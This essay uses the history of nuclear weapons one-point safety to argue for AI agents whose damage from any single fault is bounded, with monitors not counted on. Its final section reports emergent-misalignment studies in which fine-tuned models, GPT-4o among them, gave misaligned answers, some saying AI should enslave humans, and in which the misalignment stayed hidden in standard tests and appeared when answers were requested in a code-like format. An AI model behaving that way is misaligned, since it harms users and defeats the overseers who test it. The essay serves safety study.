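# Nuclear weapons one-point safety as a model for fail-safe AI design

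## What one-point safety requires

One-point safety is a design requirement for United States nuclear weapons. These weapons use a chemical high explosive to compress their nuclear material, and an accident such as an aircraft crash or a fire can set it off. A detonation that starts at any single point in the explosive must produce no significant nuclear yield. Nuclear yield is the energy that nuclear reactions release, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Carl Walske, a senior Defense Department official, gave the requirement its lasting numerical form in 1968.

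Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar question of whether anyone could build an AI agent so that no single accidental failure, wherever it began, led to catastrophe. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task, and it will sometimes fail. It may act on a misreading of an instruction, or an operator may switch off one of its safeguards by mistake. The weapons rule is attractive as a model because the people who wrote it assumed an accident would happen and limited what could follow from it. They also had to do this without weakening a machine that exists to release enormous energy on command. They were not writing about AI, so the comparison is only an analogy, and whether it holds depends a good deal on the exact terms of the rule.

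### Why one point should not be enough

In an implosion weapon, a shell of high explosive surrounds the nuclear material. The firing system detonates the shell so that the shock arrives from all sides together and compresses the material evenly. Without even compression, the material does not become compact enough, for long enough, for a chain reaction to grow large before the weapon blows itself apart. A detonation that begins at one point spreads through the explosive and pushes on the near side first. The material then shifts and deforms instead of shrinking evenly, so the detonation should produce little or no nuclear yield.

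A particular design can violate that general expectation. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), an account from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reports that designers in the 1950s could not reliably calculate how a weapon would behave in such an accident, and that experiments during the 1958–61 pause in nuclear testing exposed problems in weapons already in service.

### From separate parts to sealed weapons

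The first nuclear weapons did not need a one-point safety rule because their nuclear material was stored apart from the explosive. If the explosive went off in storage, there was no nuclear material inside it to compress. In the late 1940s, crews inserted the material only when the aircraft was on its way to the target. In the early 1950s, automatic machinery began doing this in flight, so the material could stay separate until shortly before the intended detonation. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), the source for this history, says that separation had "essentially guaranteed" safety in peacetime. Sandia Corporation, which was responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear engineering, wrote the report with help from the two nuclear design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore.

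Separation delayed a weapon's readiness, which was acceptable while commanders expected ample warning of a war. By the mid-1950s they no longer expected it, and the armed forces wanted weapons that needed almost no maintenance and could stand on alert, ready within minutes. In 1955 the United States first tested a boosted design, in which a small amount of hydrogen isotopes supplies extra neutrons and so raises the fission yield. A 1956 test series led to practical weapons. Boosted weapons were smaller, lighter and more efficient, but according to Thorn and Westervelt they made mechanical separation much harder and in some cases impossible. The separation machinery also offset some of the savings in size and weight.

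The nuclear material now sat permanently inside the explosive, so designers wanted even a fully assembled weapon to give no nuclear yield if an accident set off its explosive. They called this one-point safety because the detonation might begin at any point. Engineers at Sandia Corporation described one-point-safe design and careful arming systems as "secondary methods" of assuring safety. The primary method had been to keep the nuclear material apart from the explosive, which alert forces could no longer do. The change was made for readiness and efficiency, and safety had to catch up. An AI model with no connection to the outside world is roughly comparable to the early bomb. It is hard to see such a model doing much damage by accident, or doing an agent's job.

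### How much yield counts as none

A requirement of "no significant yield" is usable only if "significant" is defined. The definition was still unsettled in 1954, when R. E. Schreiber of Los Alamos presented four possible criteria to the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of making the weapons. The Commission's *Minutes, Forty-first Meeting of the General Advisory Committee* (1954) date the session to July. The strictest criterion was that the chain reaction should never start to grow. The second was that it should not start to grow before the weapon had blown itself apart. The third allowed some nuclear explosion, provided that a one-point detonation did no more damage than the aircraft's normal load of high explosive could do. The fourth, "safety by probability", set no limit on the explosion and required only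 that the whole sequence of events leading to an accidental nuclear explosion be unlikely enough.

Schreiber preferred the ceiling because it was workable. The choice makes sense, since the Air Force already accepted the risk of bombers crashing with conventional bombs aboard. The ceiling was still hard for the weapons of the day to meet. A rough calculation for one design gave an accidental yield of about a hundred tons of TNT, which was too high to pass. Schreiber thought the assumptions were pessimistic and the true yield was probably lower, and he expected someone to propose an experiment eventually. At the same meeting, a one-point detonation was already on the list of possible shots for a later test series in Nevada.

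The limit that lasted was far lower than an aircraft's bomb load. In June 1959 the heads of the three weapons laboratories, Norris Bradbury, Edward Teller and Julius Molnar, sent the Atomic Energy Commission model wording for the safety requirements that the military attached to each new weapon. If the high explosive detonated by any means other than the intended firing system, the nuclear yield was not to exceed the equivalent of four pounds of high explosive. By 1961 the engineers at Sandia Corporation, who reprinted this text, described four pounds as the established meaning of "significant", but they also recommended studying whether the existing safety philosophy was too restrictive for low-yield weapons.

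Neither the 1959 text as reprinted nor the 1961 report that contains it explains why the limit is four pounds rather than one or forty. Walske's 1968 criterion repeats the number without comment. There may well have been a good reason, but it isn't recorded in these documents. Someone adapting the rule to AI can therefore borrow the practice of fixing a maximum tolerable consequence in advance, but will find no method in the weapons record for choosing that maximum.

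In the same 1959 memorandum, Bradbury, Teller and Molnar argued that nobody could afford enough tests to prove that a weapon would work 99.5 per cent of the time, a goal that both the laboratories and the military had accepted. They thought it senseless to write unprovable figures into requirements, including safety requirements. Nine years later the Defense Department set a safety requirement several thousand times more demanding than the 99.5 per cent goal.

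### The 1968 criterion

The episode behind that figure explains most of its wording. Stevens, whose three-decade career centred on weapon safety, gives an insider's account in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). In 1963 the requirement was still much as the laboratory heads had proposed. It allowed a yield of no more than four pounds, however the explosive went off, unless someone had sent the normal arming and firing signals. Designers at Los Alamos tested and calculated for detonations at the outer surface of the explosive, where they expected fire or flying fragments to start one. In 1967–68, however, the estimated chance of a nuclear yield from one starting point was about one in a thousand, whereas people generally understood the requirement to mean one in a million.

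Multiplying the first estimate by the chance that a detonation would begin at that point, perhaps one in a thousand, would give one in a million, and the weapon would pass. Stevens thought this showed what is wrong with such reasoning, because the multiplication hides the error in each estimate. If both figures were too low by a factor of ten, the product would be too low by a factor of a hundred.

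Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Defense Department's link with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the Commission a new criterion in April 1968. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) reproduces it, and it has two parts:

- If a detonation begins at any one point in the high explosive system, the probability of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT equivalent must not exceed one in a million.
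- One-point safety must be inherent in the nuclear design, which means that designers must obtain it without a nuclear safing device.

The "if" at the start of the rule means that the probability applies after the detonation has begun, so the designer gets no credit for the detonation being unlikely. In the case that Stevens describes, the relevant probability would be one in a thousand, and the weapon would fail by a factor of a thousand. The word "any" means that a designer cannot average over the whole explosive and let many safe starting points make up for one bad one. In effect, the rule applies to the worst point, even if no plausible accident would start a detonation there.

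The criterion combines the third option on Schreiber's 1954 list with part of the fourth. It limits the consequences of an accident and sets a maximum probability of exceeding that limit. This probability assumes the accident has happened, so a design cannot meet the criterion merely because accidents are unlikely.

In the same months, Walske also considered a separate set of requirements, for nuclear detonations caused by faulty components. The requirements usually gave a probability of one in a million without a unit. Stevens reports Walske's worry that if the figure meant one in a million per weapon, a stockpile of around ten thousand weapons carried a national risk of about one in a hundred, which no official could defend. In March 1968 Walske therefore set the limit for such malfunctions at one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions, and at one in a million per accident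 in abnormal ones. The one-point criterion is stated per detonation. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI would have to choose among units that differ enormously in number, such as actions, tasks, deployed copies or years of service.

None of these figures is a measured frequency. Nobody has detonated a million weapons at one point each, and the laboratory heads' 1959 argument about the cost of testing is much stronger for a standard of one in a million. The expert panel's 1990 report for the House Armed Services Committee said that confidence in meeting standards of this order takes data, careful analysis of how faults combine, and "a certain amount of good judgment".

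The numerical half of the criterion has lasted. Stevens's history, printed in 2001, gives the version then in use, taken from the 1982 requirements for the W87 missile warhead. With only small changes in wording from Walske's text, it still requires that a detonation at any one point have no more than one chance in a million of producing a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

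### Inherent safety, safing devices and fail-safe design

A safing device is an added mechanism that keeps a weapon from producing nuclear yield until someone removes or switches it. The 1961 Sandia Corporation report makes the case for leaving such devices out of one-point safety. If a weapon is one-point safe by its design alone, engineers need only prevent electrical arming. If it is one-point safe only because of a device, they must also keep the device from operating too early. If the device does so and nobody notices, the weapon still looks normal, but a later crash that detonates the explosive at one point could produce an unacceptable yield.

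Safety devices still have an advantage, because some of them can block a nuclear yield even when the explosive fires at many points, as it would if the whole firing system worked perfectly. Inherent one-point safety does not protect against that. After a 1966 bomber accident in Spain, an Air Force committee under Teller recommended considering mechanical safing for nuclear weapons, so the idea had serious support when Walske wrote. The 1968 criterion allows these devices but forbids relying on them for one-point safety. The Defense and Energy Departments' broader standards for accidents are looser and accept safety devices and procedures as legitimate means of preventing a nuclear yield.

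In the strict sense, a design is fail-safe if a failure leaves the system in a harmless state. The 1961 report applies the term to parts whose failure serves "to safe the weapon rather than to arm it", and a link that melts in a fire and so cuts off the arming energy would be an example. (Later weapons used weak links of this kind alongside strong links, which block arming signals until the intended input arrives.) One-point safety does not meet this definition because it limits only the nuclear yield. The explosive has still gone off, the weapon is in pieces and people nearby may be dead.

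An AI system can also have one of these properties without the other. An agent that stops work whenever it loses contact with its supervisor is fail-safe with respect to that failure, but it might do unlimited damage through a different one. An agent whose permissions confine it to a single test machine may fail in many messy ways, but the damage is limited to that machine. Only the second agent resembles a one-point-safe weapon, and only if its confinement does not depend on a switch that can fail.

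### Accidents and acts outside the rule

A weapon that meets the criterion can still cause a disaster if its high explosive detonates and scatters plutonium over the surrounding area. The four-pound limit does not cover plutonium dispersal. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee panel found that no numerical standard for dispersal yet existed. The Energy Department had a qualitative standard that required measures to "prevent" dispersal, but its order defined "prevent" as minimising the possibility.

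Walske's 1968 wording also does not cover several detonations starting at once. It is more exact than the 1959 and 1963 texts, but those covered a broader class of accidents because they applied to every detonation except an intended one.

The largest exclusion from one-point safety is deliberate use. A one-point-safe weapon gives its full yield when its firing system works as designed, no matter who fires it, and separate standards cover unauthorised arming and launch. Engineers at Sandia Corporation warned in 1961 that measures against accidents might not stop a person who wanted to detonate the weapon, and they looked instead to coded switches and tamper resistance. This exclusion is awkward for AI because one of the failures that most worries researchers is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A misaligned agent that works steadily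 around its restrictions is more like an unauthorised user than a fire in a bomb bay.

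## How tests, calculations and accidents bore out or upset the criterion

Weapon designers had spent more than a decade trying to find out which of their weapons were one-point safe before Walske wrote the 1968 criterion. Thorn and Westervelt explain that calculations could not answer the question in the 1950s, so designers needed nuclear tests. Testers detonated the explosive at one point and measured the nuclear yield, which was practically zero for a safe design but could be equivalent to tons of TNT for an unsafe one.

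### The Nevada safety shots

The first four of these safety shots, Project 56, took place at the Nevada Test Site in November 1955 and January 1956. Three gave no nuclear yield and the fourth gave about ten tons. Testers sometimes made conditions worse than a real accident would, so a yield did not necessarily mean the weapon was unsafe. All four shots were in the open air and left plutonium on almost 900 acres of desert.

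Ten more experiments had followed by March 1958. According to the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Safety experiments November 1955*, the general purpose of the fourteen was to find out how susceptible weapons were to fission in storage and transport accidents. One of them, Pascal-A in July 1957, was the first US nuclear test deep underground. Coulomb C, in December 1957, had the largest yield, equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT, or roughly a quarter of a million times the four pounds that later became the limit.

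Officials had announced before such shots that they expected no significant nuclear yield, but on 3 January 1958 General Starbird of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote to Los Alamos that some had given significant yields. Questions about fallout had come from as far away as Los Angeles, and Hollywood had complained of spoiled film. Los Alamos replied a week later that it had learned a great deal from the shots about calculating yields, so it could be more confident of limiting the effects in future. *LASL Monthly Program Reports*, a set of notes on the records of the laboratory and the Commission, summarises both messages.

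The last test series before the moratorium ran for seven weeks in September and October 1958. It included 18 safety experiments and 19 weapons tests, according to the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Operation HARDTACK II*. Thorn and Westervelt judge that the series only partly achieved its safety aims. Some designs that had already proved their full yield appeared to be one-point safe and others did not, and nobody yet knew why. Some of the apparently safe designs still went into production and deployment.

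### The finding of June 1959

In January 1958 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, worried that his laboratory was turning into a factory for weapon designs. He thought a pause in testing "would at least force us to take stock of our whole situation". During the moratorium, which began on 31 October 1958, the designers reviewed the puzzling safety results using both their older, cruder methods of calculation and more realistic ones they had only just begun to develop.

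In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, of the group that designed fission weapons, reported that whether a design was safe seemed to depend critically on where in the explosive the detonation began. They called the result grave. It explained some of the failures in the last test series and also undermined the successes, because a test detonated at a harmless point gave little information about what would happen at a worse one. Osborne and Sayer concluded that several systems in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not be one-point safe.

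Four weapon systems that had become operational in 1958 were now in doubt. The armed forces immediately stopped production in some cases and severely restricted how crews could handle the weapons. In the same month, the heads of the three weapons laboratories were proposing the four-pound limit as standard wording. It was about to become formal policy, although designers were learning that they could not say which weapons met it.

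The laboratory saw two responsible options, adding mechanical safing devices or redesigning the weapons. It considered the devices very undesirable, and some important weapons could not accommodate them. Redesign seemed impossible without nuclear tests, which the moratorium had ruled out.

### Hydronuclear experiments

Los Alamos found a way to investigate the problem without a full test. On 26 August 1959, the laboratory proposed a series of hydronuclear experiments, which use real explosive but so little nuclear material that they release negligible nuclear energy. The first shot would contain too little nuclear material for any reaction. Later shots would add material in small steps until instruments detected a reaction that multiplied but could not sustain itself. The series would stop below an agreed energy ceiling, and the physicists expected to judge from the results how the complete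 weapon would behave.

Bradbury insisted that the President understand the full implications of the experiments, whether or not the government announced them. Eisenhower approved them on the understanding that no shot would release more nuclear energy than one pound of high explosive. Officials assured Los Alamos that such experiments did not count as weapon tests and so did not break the moratorium.

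The first shot took place underground at Los Alamos on 12 January 1960. Eight more followed within a month, and the team planned each one from the results of the one before. In a second, shorter series on the same weapon, the team began the detonation at a different point, the variable Osborne and Sayer had identified. The team then repeated the process on another stockpile weapon. By 1 April it had answered the most urgent questions, and the largest energy release so far was equivalent to about a thousandth of a pound of high explosive.

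A later series on a system close to production gave discouraging results, and its largest release was about a hundredth of a pound. The largest release of the programme, four-tenths of a pound, came in June 1961 from a modified unboosted design. Los Alamos carried out 35 experiments in all, every one under the one-pound ceiling. Livermore carried out fewer, in Nevada.

Some faults could not be repaired as soon as they were found. For the first weapon, a safer version had happened to undergo a full nuclear test before the moratorium, so Los Alamos could confidently refit the weapons in the stockpile and change further production. For the system close to production, the experiments showed what a one-point-safe design would look like, but nobody knew whether that design would give its intended yield. It had to wait until well after testing resumed in late 1961, and then needed a long series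 of nuclear tests. For other weapons, a few problems were resolved and others were left for later tests.

Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country that depends on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble when it cannot test them. They wrote this at Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, which had a stake in the question. The physicist von Hippel observes in *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* that by 1990 warhead safety had become the laboratories' leading argument against a comprehensive test ban. Thorn and Westervelt's conclusion is fair about the repairs. But the earlier nuclear tests had also falsely reassured the designers, who found the mistake during the pause in testing.

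The step-by-step method has an obvious counterpart in AI, although the comparison does not appear in these weapons sources. A developer could give an AI agent very few permissions, add more in small steps, and stop at a fixed limit on damage. The difficulty would be extrapolation. Los Alamos could extrapolate from a small amount of nuclear material to a full weapon because the physics of chain reactions connects the two, but it is much less clear what would connect an agent's behaviour with few permissions to its behaviour with many.

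### Palomares and Thule

In January 1966 a B-52 bomber carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its tanker during refuelling and crashed near Palomares in Spain. The high explosive in two of the bombs almost certainly detonated. Stevens writes that it went off when they hit the ground, and he describes the clean-up of plutonium from both. He also accounts for the other two bombs, which searchers recovered, one on land and one from the sea in April. Thorn and Westervelt report only one detonation.

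There was no nuclear yield. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of slightly contaminated soil and vegetation, and the two governments had to negotiate how much contamination could remain. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, and again the explosive detonated and scattered plutonium without a nuclear yield. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a 1990 reply to a congressional inquiry, the Livermore physicist Kidder thought that insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to detonate by fire or impact, would probably have prevented both detonations. Keeping armed bombers on the ground in peacetime would certainly have prevented them, and the Air Force adopted that practice after Thule.

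The bombs at Palomares had been through the refit that followed the hydronuclear experiments. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that the refit had cut the risk of a significant nuclear explosion by a factor of more than a thousand, but they don't show how they reached that figure. If the refitted bombs just met the later standard of one in a million, a risk a thousand times greater would be one in a thousand for each detonation. The unmodified bombs would still almost certainly have produced no nuclear yield. The good outcome in Spain is therefore hardly evidence for the refit, though it may have been an excellent decision.

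The wider accident record has a similar weakness. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1991), a longer report to Congress, summarizes some 32 major accidents over about three decades, none of which produced a nuclear yield. The first thirteen involved older weapons with a separate capsule of nuclear material, so they provide no evidence about sealed weapons. Most of the later accidents did involve sealed weapons, but nearly all of them failed to test one-point safety, because the explosive did not detonate.

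The accidents supplied better evidence about plutonium dispersal, which the criterion does not cover. In 1990, a House Armed Services Committee expert panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell estimated that the explosive in a typical warhead could contaminate roughly a hundred square kilometres downwind. Published estimates of the clean-up cost started at half a billion dollars and varied widely.

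### The three-dimensional calculations

Until the late 1980s, designers could simulate an accidental detonation only in two dimensions, which seriously limited their analysis of detonations that start off to one side. Supercomputers then became more than a hundred times faster and gained far more memory, making reasonably realistic three-dimensional calculations possible from about 1988. The Drell panel reported that the new results showed the older models were inadequate and sometimes misleading. For some warheads in the stockpile, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than previously believed.

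The public version of the panel's report does not identify these warheads. Von Hippel read it alongside Kidder's 1990 reply and connects the finding with nuclear artillery shells. A shell has to fit inside a gun barrel, which makes an effective implosion harder, so its nuclear material starts out closer to the state in which a chain reaction can grow.

Kidder named three shells, the W48, W79 and W82, that did not entirely meet the safety requirements. The W48 had been in service since 1963, before the criterion existed. The W79 entered the stockpile in 1980, twelve years after Walske's memorandum, and the W82 was still in development. The criterion had not kept the problem out of newer designs, presumably because designers were checking them with models that could not reveal it.

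Kidder wrote in September 1990 that the shells could be refitted without further nuclear tests, that other effective measures protected them in the meantime, and that they were "now one-point safe". The Drell panel praised the speed of the response but complained that other serious safety issues had gone unattended for at least a decade.

At least one of the repairs departed from the second half of the criterion, which requires one-point safety to be inherent in the design. *Nuclear Weapons Surety*, the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy's joint report to the President for 1989, records a two-year extension of the W82's development to add a nuclear safing device so that the weapon could meet the one-point criteria. Walske had ruled out meeting them this way. Kidder and the Drell panel later recommended reconsidering the inherent-safety requirement. Kidder argued that a warhead with a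 mechanical device might be safer overall than an inherently one-point-safe warhead without one, since the device also protects against detonations at several points.

In 1991 Kidder still considered the new calculations too rudimentary to certify a warhead as one-point safe. Designers used them to find the starting point likely to be most dangerous, then ran a nuclear test at that point to determine whether the warhead was safe. This improved on the 1950s because it made the search for the worst point deliberate, but it depended on being able to test. The last test in the U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), took place in September 1992. After that, confidence had to come from calculations, non-nuclear experiments and old test data.

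### What trials alone could prove

If each trial independently has a probability *p* of failing, the probability that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than *p*, a tester needs enough successes to bring that probability down to 0.05. For small values of *p*, this takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, or about three million trials for a rate of one in a million.

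| Highest failure rate to be shown | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 (99.5 per cent reliability) | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3 billion |

A single failure would raise the number of trials required for one in a million to about 4.7 million. The first row is the goal that the laboratory heads called unaffordable to prove in 1959, and their objection was reasonable. The United States carried out just over a thousand nuclear tests for all purposes. Even if all of them had been one-point tests of the same design and had succeeded, the results would have excluded only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. Accidents provide even less evidence. Ten accidental detonations without a nuclear yield, more than Palomares and Thule together supplied, would exclude only rates above about 26 per cent.

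The claim therefore has to rest on a physical model. If a test at the worst known point gives a yield far below four pounds, and the model shows that small differences between weapons change the yield only slightly, then a yield above the limit is very unlikely. This argument is reasonable and much stronger than counting successes, but it can be no more reliable than the model. Suppose there is one chance in a hundred that the model has missed a bad starting point, and that a detonation there would exceed the limit one time in a thousand. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in a hundred thousand, ten times the permitted total. One chance in a hundred seems too low, given that better calculations overturned accepted safety judgements in 1959 and again around 1988.

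One advantage AI developers have over weapons designers is that they can run an agent through three million simulated tasks, while three million nuclear tests were never feasible. The arithmetic applies only if the tasks are independent, the system does not change, and the failures that matter in use can also occur in the simulation. Testing an agent on three million easy tasks would repeat the mistake of the early safety shots, which started the detonation at a point that happened to be harmless.

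The Drell panel accepted numerical risk estimates as useful but did not treat them as proof. It argued that nobody could model every detail of such complex systems or foresee every type of accident. Experiments and independent teams assigned to find flaws in the designs could increase confidence. But "it remains physically impossible to confirm quantitatively for all contingencies" that a weapon has achieved a risk as low as one in a million or one in a billion. The panel advised identifying the largest sources of risk and looking for technology that would remove them.

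## The case for designing AI so that no single failure is catastrophic

Like weapons designers, AI developers have trouble estimating small probabilities. Nobody can credibly estimate how likely an agent is to misread an instruction in a damaging way, or how likely it is that something has gone wrong in its training. One-point safety is attractive mainly because it does not require these estimates.

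### The criterion rewritten for AI

Adapted to AI, Walske's 1968 criterion would still have two parts:

- Once any single fault in a declared class has occurred, the probability that harm exceeds a stated limit must not exceed a stated figure.
- The system must meet this requirement without relying on a separate safeguard.

Neither Walske nor the AI researchers who favour safety by design wrote the rule in this form. If *F* is the class of faults, *H* the harm, *L* the limit on harm and *p* the stated probability, the first part requires that P(*H* > *L* | *f*) ≤ *p* for every fault *f* in *F*. As with the weapons rule, a developer cannot average across faults or get credit for a fault being rare.

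The class of faults is the hardest part to define. A weapon's high explosive is a physical object with edges, so "any one point" covers every starting point, including those nobody has thought to test. An AI agent has no such boundary. A developer could list a misread instruction, a wrong figure from a database, a malicious command hidden in an email and a bad batch of training data, but the list would always be incomplete. It seems better to define the class by where a fault enters the system. The developer could assume that the model may produce any output, for any reason. That is probably the closest AI can come to "any one point", because it includes unforeseen faults. It is also very demanding, since the developer can't rely on the model's good behaviour and has to contain the harm entirely by limiting what the model can reach.

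Applying one-point safety to AI requires a way to measure harm. Nuclear yield is a single quantity that instruments can measure, whereas an AI agent might lose money, disclose private records or shut down a service, and each of these would need its own limit. The permitted probability of exceeding a limit could start at the weapons figure of one in a million per fault, for want of a better one. To check that a system stays within these limits without relying on a safeguard, a developer can imagine the safeguard switched off and ask whether the harm could then exceed them.

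### An agent that makes payments

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. It has $2 million in its main account and decides that no single fault should cost it more than $10,000, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of a larger loss. (The figures are invented.)

In one design, the agent can draw only on a separate account that holds $10,000. The account has no overdraft, and only an employee can refill it, after checking the latest payments. The agent might misread an invoice, fall for a fraud or start paying everybody twice, but the company would lose at most $10,000 before somebody looked, even if the developer did not know why the agent had failed.

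In the other design, the agent can draw on the full $2 million, and a second AI system, the monitor, reviews each payment and stops 99.9 per cent of the bad ones. If a fault produces one bad payment of $50,000, the chance of exceeding the limit is one in a thousand, which is a thousand times too high. If the fault produces a hundred such payments and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. To meet the standard against a hundred attempts, the monitor could miss only about one bad payment in a hundred million. To show this by trials alone, the monitor would have to catch some 300 million bad payments without missing any. In practice the errors would probably not be independent, because a monitor that accepts one forged invoice is likely to accept others like it, so a breach would be less likely but much larger.

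The second part of the criterion makes this arithmetic unnecessary. The monitor is a separate safeguard, and the fault can reach the whole $2 million if the monitor is switched off. The monitor may still be well worth having, since it can catch small frauds that the account limit doesn't stop, but the company shouldn't count on it to prevent the largest loss.

The separate account has weaknesses too. The agent cannot pay a $40,000 invoice, so someone will eventually suggest refilling the account automatically. If software adds $10,000 every night without a check, a persistent fault could empty the main account in 200 days. The limit also doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as disclosing suppliers' bank details, much as the four-pound limit doesn't cover the spread of plutonium. And if the company runs fifty agents on the same model, each with its own account, one fault in the model could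 cost $500,000, so the limit has to apply to the total loss from a single fault across all the accounts.

### Who argues for safety by design

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger thinks one-point safety and the strong and weak links probably prevented some accidental nuclear explosions, which might have started a nuclear war. These safeguards required technical insight and little-known people who pushed for them. Roger suspects that reducing catastrophic risk from AI may be similar. Roger also compares the tension between usefulness and safety in AI restrictions to the tension between making a weapon fire reliably on command and reliably preventing it from firing otherwise.

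The historical part of this is hard to confirm because so few accidents tested one-point safety. The modern system of strong and weak links entered the stockpile only in 1977, after the worst crashes. Roger's point about effort doesn't depend on any of this, and the history of the weapons supports it.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case by analogy with civilian nuclear reactors. According to the paper, early reactor designs had inherent weaknesses that engineers kept in check with added safety devices, and disasters such as Chernobyl showed that this was not enough. Aydin and colleagues see the same pattern in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection (pre-training) and only afterwards train it to follow human values. Aydin and colleagues propose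 rewriting the pre-training text as the experience of a single learner, ordered from simple to complex and with values present from the start, so that a model's skills would be hard to separate from its values.

This is close in spirit to the second half of Walske's criterion, although Aydin and colleagues do not mention nuclear weapons. They report no experiment, and they accept that early alignment might be only an additional layer of security. Unlike the first half of the criterion, their proposal sets neither a limit on harm nor a maximum probability of exceeding that limit.

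Both are central to "guaranteed safe" AI, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines by three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier then produces a proof that the system will not violate the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it will. Dalrymple and colleagues cite precedents including aircraft, bridges and nuclear power plants, and don't rest their case on nuclear weapons.

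Dalrymple and colleagues are more permissive than Walske about redundancy. If two redundant components each fail independently at most once in *n* cases, they would accept a combined failure rate of one in *n*². Walske's rule makes no such allowance for a second component. The larger difficulty is the world model, which has to include every future effect that matters to the specification. Modeling the payment agent's account takes little more than bookkeeping, but modeling the effects of an agent that negotiates contracts or advises patients would be far harder. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even "harm" is difficult to define formally.

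In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing the agent altogether. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with estimated probabilities, but it would not pursue goals in the world. They base their case on the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a risk is severe but its likelihood is unknown, and not on nuclear weapons. Used alone, a Scientist AI would be an attempt at inherent safety. But they also suggest using it to estimate the harm from another agent's proposed actions and block the dangerous ones. It would then be a monitor, and would get no credit under the rewritten criterion, however trustworthy it was. Another measure they list, reducing the scope of an AI system's actions, is much closer to the separate account.

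### Narrow faults with broad effects

A fault in a model's training on one subject can affect its behaviour on others, so developers can't assume that the damage will be limited to that subject. The best evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes misaligned behaviour on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further on a small specialised dataset, in this case 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Nothing in the dataset marked the code as insecure. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the new model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original model gave none. Some answers recommended that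 AI enslave humans.

The rate on a larger set of questions was 5.9 per cent, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, showed no misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code. Other researchers then fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and got malicious answers up to 40 per cent of the time.

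In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect in many more settings. They produced it by training models on incorrect advice about subjects from car maintenance to law. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and an automatic grader rewards some of them, in this case the wrong ones. The misalignment looked easy to repair, since training on about 200 harmless examples removed it from their tests of a model fine-tuned on insecure code.

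Misalignment that no longer appears in standard tests may only have become harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked it to answer the same questions in a format resembling computer code, the rate was 22.3 per cent. Even 10,000 harmless examples, added after training on insecure code, did not reliably remove the problem. Weapons designers discovered a similar gap in their safety tests in 1959, when they learned that they had been detonating the explosive at the wrong points.

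The exact rates are less reliable than the effect itself. Researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers, and Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found that the misalignment rate for identical answers ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the judge and how they applied the threshold. They also fine-tuned a small model on harmless but odd material. It gave misaligned answers 5.88 per cent of the time after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and 4.52 per cent after training on scatological themes. They reasonably conclude that some reported misalignment may come from any unusual training, not bad training in particular. This should concern a developer who wants to contain faults, because it makes harmless-looking data another possible cause.

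Some newer models seem more resistant. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and scored the change on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result). Scores ranged from 0.565 to 0.001, and the two most recent models had the lowest. The 0.001 may be partly an artefact, because the fine-tuning method altered only parts of that model's unusual architecture. The other recent model scored 0.079 overall but 0.425 for deception.

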